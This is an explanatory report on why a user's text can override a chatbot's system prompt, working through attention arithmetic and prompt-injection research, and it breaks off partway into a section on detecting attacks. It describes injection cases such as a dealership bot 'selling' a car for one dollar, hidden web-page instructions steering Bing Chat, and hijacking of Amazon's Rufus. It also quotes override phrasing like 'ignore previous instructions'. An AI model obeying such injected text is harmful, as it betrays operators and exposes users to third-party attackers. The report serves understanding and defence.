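# Attention, system prompts and prompt injection: why a user's text can override a chatbot's instructions

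## What a system prompt is and what it means to override it

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a chatbot's operator (the company or person who builds a product on a language model) places at the start of the model's input, before the conversation. It might tell the model to act as a support agent for one shop, to stick to recipes, or to keep a certain tone. Users usually don't see it, but they can sometimes get the model to do something it rules out. This is called an instruction override, in which the model follows a user's instruction that conflicts with the system prompt.

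A user can override a system prompt without attacking the model. For example, the operator of a language-practice app might write a system prompt that tells the model to reply only in French. A user then asks when the French Revolution began and requests the answer in English. Both instructions are clear, but no reply can satisfy both. The user has overridden the system prompt if the model answers in English rather than French.

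### From separate messages to one sequence

The operator's application stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each has content and a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool (the output of programs the model calls, such as a web search). The model's input, however, must be a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A short piece of formatting code called a chat template converts the list by writing the messages out one after another with role markers between them. These markers are special tokens or tags that label each stretch of text.

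Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, has an example in which the system prompt asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template turns this into a single string made up of a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the question, another end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The French conflict would look the same, with the operator's sentence about French near the start and the user's request for English near the end. Hugging Face warns that without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it, because it only continues a sequence.

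Different models use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between an opening and a closing token, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each turn. A model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. A marker therefore has no built-in meaning, and it identifies the operator only to the extent that the model has been trained to treat it that way.

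*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) sketches the markers' rather improvised history. Around 2020, people who wanted answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 typed speaker labels into their prompts, like the names in a play script. GPT-3's training data contained plenty of dialogue, so it continued the script with a plausible answer. In 2022, ChatGPT turned these labels into fixed markers, which software now inserts. A user of a hosted chatbot generally can't add one, because the provider's software can split the typed characters of a marker into ordinary tokens. The label is therefore fairly secure, but that doesn't guarantee the model will treat text according to its label.

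### How the model continues the sequence

Most chatbots run on a decoder-only transformer, a neural network that predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Given a sequence $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the turn. No separate program looks up the operator's rules and checks the request against them. In the French case, the language of the reply depends on whether a French opening word such as "La" or an English one such as "The" gets the higher probability after the assistant marker. The first word becomes part of the input for the second, so a reply that opens in English tends to stay in English.

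Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence (it matches vectors called queries and keys to decide where to read, and copies vectors called values). A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so that every position carries a running total, the residual stream:

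$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The system prompt can affect the next token only through that vector, and attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions.

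A causal mask prevents each position from attending to any later one, so position $i$ has access only to positions 1 to $i$. Because the system prompt comes first, the model computes the same vectors for it whatever the user goes on to write. The user therefore can't erase or rewrite the instruction about French, which stays unaltered at every layer even while the model answers in English. But the user's text can change how much of that instruction reaches the later positions and how the later layers process it. The user's tokens can also attend to the system prompt, so by the upper layers their vectors may already mix some of the operator's instruction with the user's text.

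The attention mask limits which tokens the model can attend to by their position, regardless of who wrote them. Each layer applies the same learned weights to the operator's tokens and the user's. The model gives the operator's text priority only if it has learned to do so.

### The order that developers intend

Developers do want it to count for more. The instruction hierarchy is the intended order of authority: system prompt over user, user over tool output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lays out a longer version. Fixed rules that nobody can override stand at the top, and below them come OpenAI's own messages, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. (The vocabulary is a trap here: the document reserves "system" for OpenAI's messages, and what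 most operators call their system prompt is its "developer" message.)

One of OpenAI's worked examples is close to the French case. An operator sets up a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and forbids it to give away solutions. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the approved reply, the model gives another hint instead. Elsewhere OpenAI tells the model to respect the implied intent of an instruction as well as its wording, which leaves some room for judgement. An operator who asked for French because most customers speak it might be happy for the model to answer an English speaker in English, though the word "only" in the instruction makes that reading harder to defend.

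Users are also allowed to change many of a chatbot's defaults. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse, because the user's instructions outrank that default. In this report, "override" refers only to cases where the chatbot follows a user's instruction over one that was supposed to outrank it.

When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. The user's request for English comes after the operator's request for French, so only the operator's higher rank keeps French in force. A model that had learned to favor later instructions but lost track of rank would switch to English.

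All this describes a preference that OpenAI trains into its models. The application sets the role of each message, which guarantees the label, but no part of the system guarantees that the model acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that makes a model follow the instruction in that text instead of the one it was meant to follow. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside first posted examples of it. In these examples, GPT-3 was supposed to translate English text into French, but the text contained an instruction to output a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. Willison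 (2022) explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers were building products by joining a user's text to a prompt they had written beforehand, and the model received both as a single string.

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack in which a user types a database command into a form field and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but he noted that one GPT-3 model already accepted the instruction and the input as separate parameters, and injection still worked on it. In April 2023 he added that such a separation looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. The arithmetic in the previous pages suggests why: the model processes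 the instruction and the input as one sequence, even when the programmer supplies them separately.

Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied the attacks more systematically and found that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the model's task with another, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal the operator's instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds that they targeted text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and that the attacks were highly sensitive to delimiters, the characters that separate one part of a prompt from another. These early experiments tested user text against an operator's instructions without the role markers that came with chat models, so they don't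 show how well those markers work.

In all these cases the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker can also be a third party. Once a chatbot searches the web or reads email, someone can plant an instruction in a page or a message and wait for the model to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Text that the user could not see on a web page could steer the assistant reading the page. The user is the victim in this kind of attack, and the boundary that fails is between the user and tool output, whereas in a direct injection the user attacks the operator and the boundary that fails is between the system prompt and user text. Results about one boundary may not apply to the other.

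Some cases fall between the two. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot. The text contains an instruction, which arrives under the user's marker even though the user never meant it as a request.

People also use "prompt injection" more loosely. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* counts getting past a model's safety guardrails as prompt injection, though others call this jailbreaking and it need not involve an operator's instructions. In June 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address, and The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) also called that prompt injection. By the newspaper's description, the bot never asked for proof of ownership, which looks more like a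 missing check than one instruction overriding another.

### Why operators care

The best-known direct case happened in December 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer whose website had a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, one visitor got it to write code for a problem in fluid dynamics. Another, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every offer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, and the bot accepted. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry attributes the result to a user who had manipulated the chatbot's objective.

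Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into 'selling' him a Chevy* reports that the dealership did not hand over the car, which sells for over $76,000 fully equipped, and shut the chatbot down. How clearly this counts as an override depends on the dealer's system prompt. If that prompt never mentioned prices or off-topic requests, the model acted against the chatbot's obvious purpose without breaking an explicit rule. OpenAI evidently thinks the purpose should have been enough for the model to refuse, since its *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user demands a car for one dollar from a car-sales bot, and the correct response is to decline.

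A company may be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the Canadian case of Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. Nobody had overridden the chatbot's instructions, so the case doesn't settle who is liable when a customer persuades a chatbot to make a promise. Operators also pay for the computing that a hijacked chatbot uses. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes how users in late 2025 and early 2026 got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to ignore its retail instructions and used the underlying general-purpose model for free.

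These incidents don't show what happened inside the model. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a user's instruction can override the system prompt. The first is that attention shifts, so the positions producing the reply draw more on the user's instruction and less on the system prompt. The second is that the model misidentifies who is speaking and gives user text the operator's authority. The third is that the model may recognize both instructions and who gave them well enough, but its training never taught it to prefer the operator when they conflict.

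## How attention divides influence between the system prompt and the user's text

The operator's instruction and the user's request reach the vector that decides between "La" and "The" only through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that chatbots still use. They built it for machine translation, and it fits on one line:

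$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation for two much newer models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of the tokens' queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Every layer does the calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

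### One head, step by step

Take one head and the last position of the prompt, position $n$. The head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position $j$ by three matrices, whose numbers come from training:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Attention compares the query $q_j$ with the keys of other tokens to determine how much position $j$ reads from each. Other positions' queries are compared with the key $k_j$ in the same way, and the value $v_j$ is the information those positions receive when they read position $j$. All three vectors are much shorter than $x_j$. In the 2017 model, $x_j$ had 512 numbers and each head's vectors had 64, so a head uses a small part of the information in the residual stream.

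The head then compares the query at position $n$ with the key of every token and gets an attention score for each:

$$s_j = \frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, so it is large when they point in a similar direction. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in each vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues note in a footnote that if the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. With 64 components, its standard deviation is 8. Without the divisor, a token whose score was one standard deviation above another's would get $e^8$, or about 3,000, times its weight, rather than 2.7 times. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger gaps between scores would leave softmax with extremely small gradients, the signals that training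 relies on.

Next the head applies the causal mask by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. This makes no difference at position $n$, because nothing comes after it.

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{s_t}}$$

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, the head can't lower them all at once, even when no token is relevant. In many models the excess weight goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but passes on little information. According to Shilov and colleagues, the sink is usually the special token that begins the sequence, while GPT-OSS has a sink built into its softmax.

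Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix converts the result back to the length of the residual stream:

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad x_n \leftarrow x_n + W_O\, o$$

The arrow means that the sum replaces the old $x_n$. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that these steps contain two separate operations. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves. Once a position has given a token a certain weight, the token's effect on the output depends only on the token itself. The counter-instruction's value vector is the same whichever later position reads it, and the head has no later step for checking where the token came from.

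### From many heads to one word

Vaswani and colleagues described a layer as placing its heads' outputs side by side and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so each head in a layer contributes independently of the others.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so it computes 5,120 sets of attention weights over the same prompt at each position. One head may put most of its weight on the system prompt while another puts most on the user's last sentence. "The attention to the system prompt" is therefore defined only for a particular head or a particular way of averaging across heads.

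Heads that attend to different text don't necessarily cancel each other out. Each head writes to a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector at the last position can therefore hold traces of both "reply in French" and "answer in English", and later layers process both.

The final score of each candidate token $y$, called its logit, is the dot product of the finished vector with a stored vector $r_y$, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

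$$z_y = r_y \cdot x_n^{(L)}, \qquad P(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can break $z_y$ into parts. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the direct contribution of token $j$ through one head as

$$c_j = \alpha_j \,\bigl(r_y \cdot W_O v_j\bigr)$$

The first factor is the attention weight. The second is the alignment between what the token passes on and the candidate word, which can be negative. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network. It also leaves out any effect the head has on the output through later layers, and covers only its direct effect.

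That omission matters for an instruction such as "reply only in French". Elhage and colleagues studied small models without feed-forward networks and found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, making a token they read more likely to come next. Copying the system prompt in this way would make the word "French" more likely, which doesn't help the model reply in French. Making "La" the most likely next token takes more than one layer, because either the value vectors must already carry something closer to "write French words" or later layers must convert the instruction into French words.

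### The attention share of a span

The attention share of a stretch of text is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way for the system prompt. *HIPO* (2026) records the same sum for both the system prompt and the user prompt, at the last position before the reply, but cautions that these weights are not strict causal proof.

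Every weight in a head has the same denominator, so the sum is easy to write out. For a system prompt $S$,

$$A_S = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{s_t}}$$

Let $n_S$ be the number of tokens in the system prompt and $\bar{e}_S$ the average of $e^{s_j}$ over them, with $n_U$ and $\bar{e}_U$ for the user text. Dividing one share by the other removes the denominator:

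$$\frac{A_S}{A_U} = \frac{n_S}{n_U} \cdot \frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}_U}$$

So a span can increase its attention relative to another by having more tokens or keys that better match the query. If all the tokens within each span have the same score, the second fraction becomes $e^{s_S - s_U}$, and one extra point of score has the same effect as having about 2.7 times as many tokens. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that individual weights also shrink roughly in proportion to $1/L$ as the number of tokens $L$ grows. Everything added to a conversation therefore has to share the same total weight with the text already there.

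Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. As Shilov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor, which cancels. So a system prompt's score can be high only relative to the scores of the text around it.

Neither fraction includes a term for authority. If a token in the system prompt and a token in the user's text have the same key, they get the same score and weight, even though the operator wrote one of them.

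### How a role could enter the calculation

At the bottom of the network, the word "English" starts from the same stored vector whether the operator or the user wrote it. Information about its role has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious source is the role markers. A head in a lower layer can read the marker that opens the system message and write a trace of it into each of the message's tokens. Suppose that by some later layer the vector at position $j$ is the sum of a content part $c_j$ and a role part $\rho_j$. The key is a linear function of that vector, so (again leaving out normalisation) the score splits in two:

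$$s_j = \frac{q_n \cdot W_K c_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_n \cdot W_K \rho_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The second term is the closest a standard attention head comes to giving the system prompt authority. It raises the system prompt's scores if training has produced a query that matches the trace left by a system marker. Without such a query, the term is near zero and could be negative. Values split in the same way, so a token's role can also change what the token passes on. But other features of the text could leave a trace similar to the marker's.

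Shilov and colleagues supply the missing term by labelling every token as trusted, untrusted or template and adding a learned amount to its score according to that label. The application provides the labels, so the model doesn't have to infer which sources are trusted. They normally label tool output as untrusted and both system prompts and user text as trusted, so that setup wouldn't help the operator who wants French. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Zeng and colleagues mention among earlier work, adds a learned vector for each token's role to that token's starting vector, so $\rho_j$ is present from the first layer.

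### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe one attention head at the last position before the reply, in a conversation where the operator has asked for replies in French.

The system prompt has 20 tokens, each with score 1. The user's message has 60 tokens, each with score 0. A system token contributes $e^1 = 2.718$ to the sum and a user token contributes $e^0 = 1$:

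$$A_S = \frac{20 \times 2.718}{20 \times 2.718 + 60 \times 1} = \frac{54.4}{114.4} = 47.5\%$$

The user has three times as many tokens, but the better match almost makes up for it.

Suppose the user's message is still 60 tokens long, but 8 of them form a counter-instruction, the request to answer in English, and match the query well, with a score of 3. Each of these 8 tokens contributes $e^3 = 20.09$, and the other 52 still contribute 1 each.

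| Span | Tokens | Score | Sum of exp(score) | Share | Value per token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 20 | 1 | 54.4 | 20.4% | +1 | +0.204 |
| Counter-instruction | 8 | 3 | 160.7 | 60.2% | −1 | −0.602 |
| Other user text | 52 | 0 | 52.0 | 19.5% | 0 | 0 |
| All tokens | 80 | | 267.1 | 100% | | −0.398 |

The counter-instruction, a tenth of the tokens, now gets 60.2% of the weight, and the system prompt's share has fallen from 47.5% to 20.4%. Most of this shift comes from the exponential in softmax, because a lead of two points gives each token of the counter-instruction $e^2$, or 7.4, times the weight of a system token. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes the same effect when a user tries to extract the operator's prompt. The query's tokens had only slightly higher scores than those of the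 operator's defensive instructions, and the paper explains formally how softmax can turn such a small lead into a much larger gap in weight.

Shares are only half of the calculation, because the head passes on values. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the values be single numbers, where +1 pushes towards French and −1 towards English. The system tokens have value +1, the counter-instruction −1 and the other user text 0. Before the counter-instruction, the head's output is $0.475 \times 1 = +0.475$. Afterwards it is

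$$0.204 \times (+1) + 0.602 \times (-1) + 0.195 \times 0 = -0.398$$

The head has gone from favoring French to favoring English.

Suppose instead that the counter-instruction's values are only a third as large, $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ per token. All the scores, weights and shares stay exactly as in the table, but the output is now $0.204 - 0.201 = +0.003$, or about zero. Someone who looked only at attention weights would see the same 60.2% in both cases and couldn't tell whether the head favors English or is neutral. In general, the output is the average value $\mu$ of each span, weighted by the span's share:

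$$o = A_S\,\mu_S + A_C\,\mu_C + A_R\,\mu_R$$

Here $C$ is the counter-instruction and $R$ is the rest. If two spans have the same average value, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result for deleting tokens from a head's input. If the deleted and remaining tokens have nearly the same average value, rescaling the remaining tokens' weights can keep the output close to the original, even when the deleted tokens held much of the attention.

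An attention sink weakens the head's output toward English but doesn't reverse it. If we add one more token with score 5.6 and value 0, it takes about half of the attention weight. The system prompt's share drops to about 10% and the counter-instruction's to about 30%, so the output shrinks from −0.398 to about −0.2.

To turn this output into a word, suppose that "La" and "The" are the only candidates, and that the logit for "La" minus the logit for "The" is 4 times the head's output. An output of +0.475 then gives "La" a probability of 87%, and −0.398 gives it 17%. Suppose there is also a second head with the same values, whose query doesn't match the counter-instruction, so that all 60 user tokens still have score 0. Its output is still +0.475. The two heads' outputs add up to +0.077, which gives "La" a probability of 58%, so a counter-instruction that dominates one head doesn't necessarily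 determine the reply.

The example also shows how strong a role signal would have to be. The system prompt and the counter-instruction balance when their sums of exp(score) are equal. For that, every system token needs an extra

$$\ln\frac{160.7}{54.4} \approx 1.08$$

points of score. If the role term from the previous section adds more than 1.08, this head favors French again, even though the user's request hasn't changed and still matches the query better on content. A larger value per system token would do the same job. Training could teach a model either of these, or both in different heads.

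### The same sum in a real model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, applied this signed calculation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts with two incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. Zeng multiplied each attention weight by the token's value, converted the result into a contribution to the logit of the next token, and summed the contributions for each instruction over all heads and layers. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the system's tokens contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.52% of cases. Zeng also tested prompts with both instructions in the user's message and one of them presented as the majority view. The majority-view instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71.01% of those cases.

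The first figure partly reflects the outcome, because Zeng measured contributions to the token that the model actually predicted. If the model is about to obey the user, the user's tokens will tend to have made that token more likely. The figure also depends on the first word of the reply. That word is a good indication of which instruction the model is following when they conflict over language, but a poor one when they conflict over how many sentences to write, because a reply that follows either instruction could begin with the same word. This may partly explain why the two instructions pushed in opposite directions in only 25.61% of the system–user conflicts. The worked example, where the contributions are +1 and −1, is therefore not typical by this measure.

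There is one published picture of the attention weights in a language conflict, from Zeng and colleagues. The system prompt asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model fails by beginning its answer with "Je". The attention weights concentrate on the user's instruction, especially in later layers. Zeng and colleagues call the case representative, but it is a single prompt.

### What competition for weight implies

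In the worked example, the system prompt's tokens kept the same keys, values and scores, and their exponentiated scores still added up to 54.4. Their share of the attention fell because the denominator grew from 114.4 to 267.1. The other 52 user tokens lost weight by the same factor, so each system token still has 2.7 times the weight of an ordinary user token.

A small change shows the general rule. If the scores of the counter-instruction $C$ all rise by a small amount $\delta$, then

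$$\frac{\partial A_C}{\partial \delta} = A_C(1 - A_C), \qquad \frac{\partial A_S}{\partial \delta} = -A_S A_C$$

When one span's scores rise, every other span's share of attention falls in proportion to its previous size. With the numbers in the table, adding another 0.1 to the counter-instruction's scores would lower the system prompt's share by about 1.2 percentage points. The same rule can help the operator, because raising the system prompt's scores increases its share. As Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adding a constant $c$ to all the scores in a span multiplies the span's sum of exponentiated scores by $e^c$. Attention steering is based on this effect.

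Zeng and colleagues note that changing a token's value affects only that token's contribution, while changing its weight also affects other tokens' contributions through softmax. A user's instruction can therefore reduce the system prompt's effect either by taking weight away from the system prompt or by adding an opposing value to the same weighted sum.

Making tokens compete for weight is a design choice. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also reports experiments that replace softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. In the example, a sigmoid gives each system token a weight of 0.73 whatever the user writes. The 20 system tokens contribute +14.6 both before and after the counter-instruction, which adds −7.6. The total falls by about half but still favors French. An instruction can therefore have less effect on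 the reply without losing any attention weight.

If the user asks a longer question whose tokens have values of 0, the system prompt's share of attention falls and the head's output moves towards zero, but never turns negative. Most text in a conversation has this effect, reducing the weight on the operator's instruction without pushing the output in the opposite direction. Whether the reply then switches to English depends on what else favors English, such as the language of the question.

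For simplicity, the example keeps the system tokens' scores at 1 while the user's text changes, which favors the system prompt. The causal mask prevents the user's text from altering the system prompt's keys, but the query comes from the last position, which has already taken in information from the user's message in earlier layers. A counter-instruction can therefore change the query, and with it the system tokens' scores. If those scores fell to 0.5, for example, the system prompt's share would drop further, from 20.4% to 13.4%.

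### How later tokens carry the system prompt forward

In a network with many layers, the last position can also read the system prompt indirectly. A head in layer 5 can copy part of the operator's instruction into the vector of a later token, and a head in layer 20 can then read that token. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because together the two heads move information as a single head would. In the small two-layer models they studied, virtual heads played no significant role, so the evidence for this kind of relay comes from larger models and other tasks.

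*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and periods can store a summary of the text before them. In short stories about what characters liked and disliked, they carried the sentiment of the preceding phrases. The paper compared the importance of these summaries with that of the phrases by replacing the model's internal vectors at selected positions. The summaries were 0.29 times as important as the phrases when the prompt ended directly afterwards, and 1.15 times as important when 22 more tokens came in between. A system prompt is usually much further than that from the reply, but the result is about sentiment and may not extend to instructions.

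Relays can also compensate for one another. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word that its tokenizer has split into pieces. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once reduced the measure of success at the last piece by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. In the five-token words, the joint damage was 1.6 times the sum of the damage from corrupting each piece alone, so the intact pieces had partly made up for a single corrupted one.

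It is hard to remove the influence of a piece of text by blocking attention to it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It set the attention scores between the final position and the question to minus infinity in every layer, so the final position could not attend to the question directly. With the question placed after the image, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the early layers had already copied the question's content into the punctuation and formatting tokens after it, which the final position could still attend to.

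In a chatbot's prompt, the markers between the user's message and the reply sit in a similar place. Suppose we add four of them to the worked example, each with a score of 2, and earlier layers have filled them with the operator's request, so that their value is +1. They take 10.0% of the weight. The system prompt's share falls to 18.3%, but tokens that push towards French now get 28.3% in total, and the head's output rises from −0.398 to −0.259. If the markers had picked up the request for English instead, with value −1, the attention weights would be the same but the output would be −0.458.

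## The view that attention shifts to the user's instruction

The first explanation of instruction override is that a chatbot relies largely on certain attention heads to find the instructions in its prompt before it starts to reply. With an ordinary prompt, these heads put a lot of weight on the operator's instruction. If the user's text contains a competing instruction, that instruction's keys match the same queries and draw weight away from the operator's instruction, so the reply follows the user.

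This view is appealing because it relies only on the softmax arithmetic already described and explains how one short sentence can override a long system prompt. It predicts that a competing instruction will lower the original instruction's share of attention in these heads, and that the share will fall further when the model follows the competing instruction than when it does not.

### Why a counter-instruction would match the same heads

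Attention heads develop different specialties during training. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds that earlier researchers had found. Induction heads continue patterns in the prompt, and successor heads step through sequences such as numbers or days of the week. A small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, carry "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate and have a strong causal effect on the output.

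If some heads specialize in finding the current task, their query at the last position matches text that looks like a task. Such text plausibly includes sentences with an imperative verb that specify what the output should look like. "Answer in English" matches about as well as "reply only in French" does. When the attention score is split into a content term and a role term, as earlier, both sentences get a high content term, so only the role term could favor the operator's instruction.

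This argument is partly an analogy, since stepping from Monday to Tuesday is much simpler than finding an instruction. Shilov and colleagues also caution that instruction following is spread over many heads and layers, so a single "instruction head" is an idealization.

### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues tested the idea directly, using inputs that each had an instruction, such as correcting the grammar of a text, followed by data to work on. In the attacks, the data also contained an instruction for a different task. This second instruction often followed a separator, a phrase or some characters suggesting that the first task was finished or no longer applied.

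For four of their five models, they put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. For the fifth, Gemma-2-9B, they put both in the user's message. Most of their results therefore concern the boundary between system prompt and user text. However, this user text is material to process, like something a user has pasted in, and not the user's own request.

Hung and colleagues measured the share of attention each head gave to the original instruction at the last input token, just before the model generates its first output token. In Llama-3-8B, some heads, particularly in the early and middle layers, gave that instruction a much higher share on clean inputs than on attacked ones. On attacked inputs, the attention had shifted to the injected instruction, which they called the distraction effect.

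They then summed the shares over all heads and compared types of attack. The simplest type just appended the second instruction to the data, and the most elaborate combined several separators. Types that succeeded more often left less total attention on the original instruction, which Hung and colleagues took as a direct correlation between the effect and an attack's success. But attacks with several separators are also longer, and extra tokens lower the instruction's share even if they are harmless. The comparison also covers only a handful of attack types, and it doesn't show that, within one type, successful attacks drew more attention than failed ones.

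### How Attention Tracker finds its heads

Most heads show the effect weakly or not at all, so Hung and colleagues built a detector, Attention Tracker, around the few that show it clearly, which they call the important heads. To find them, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave each to the model as data, with an instruction to say a particular word. They then made an attacked copy of each sentence by appending an order to ignore the instruction and say something else.

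For each head this gives 30 attention shares on clean inputs and 30 on attacked ones. Call their means $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{attack}}$ and their standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{attack}}$. A head counts as important if

$$(\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

Hung and colleagues set $k = 4$, so the means must differ by more than four times the sum of the two standard deviations. Suppose a hypothetical head's average share falls from 0.60 to 0.25, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The gap of 0.35 exceeds $4 \times 0.07 = 0.28$, so the head qualifies. With the same means but standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05, the gap would have to exceed 0.44, so the head would not qualify. The rule can therefore select a head whose attention falls reliably over one with a larger but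 more variable fall.

The focus score of a new input is the instruction's average share over the set $H$ of important heads:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} A_I^{(h)}$$

Here $A_I^{(h)}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to the instruction. Attention Tracker rejects the input if the focus score is below a chosen threshold. The model already computes these attention weights when it processes the prompt, so the check adds very little computation.

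Hung and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how their result for Llama-3-8B on one dataset varied with $k$. The head counts are approximate and based on the model's 32 layers of 32 heads each.

| Heads used | Share of all heads | Number of heads | AUROC |
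|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| $k = 0$ | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| $k = 1$ | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| $k = 2$ | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
| $k = 3$ | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| $k = 5$ | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Using three heads out of about a thousand worked better than using all of them. The row for $k = 0$ shows that the average share fell in 83.5% of heads, but some fall is almost automatic because the attacked inputs were the clean sentences with extra text added. The strict threshold matters because it excludes these small, unreliable drops.

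In all five models, most of the important heads were in the first few layers or the middle ones.

### How well it detects attacks

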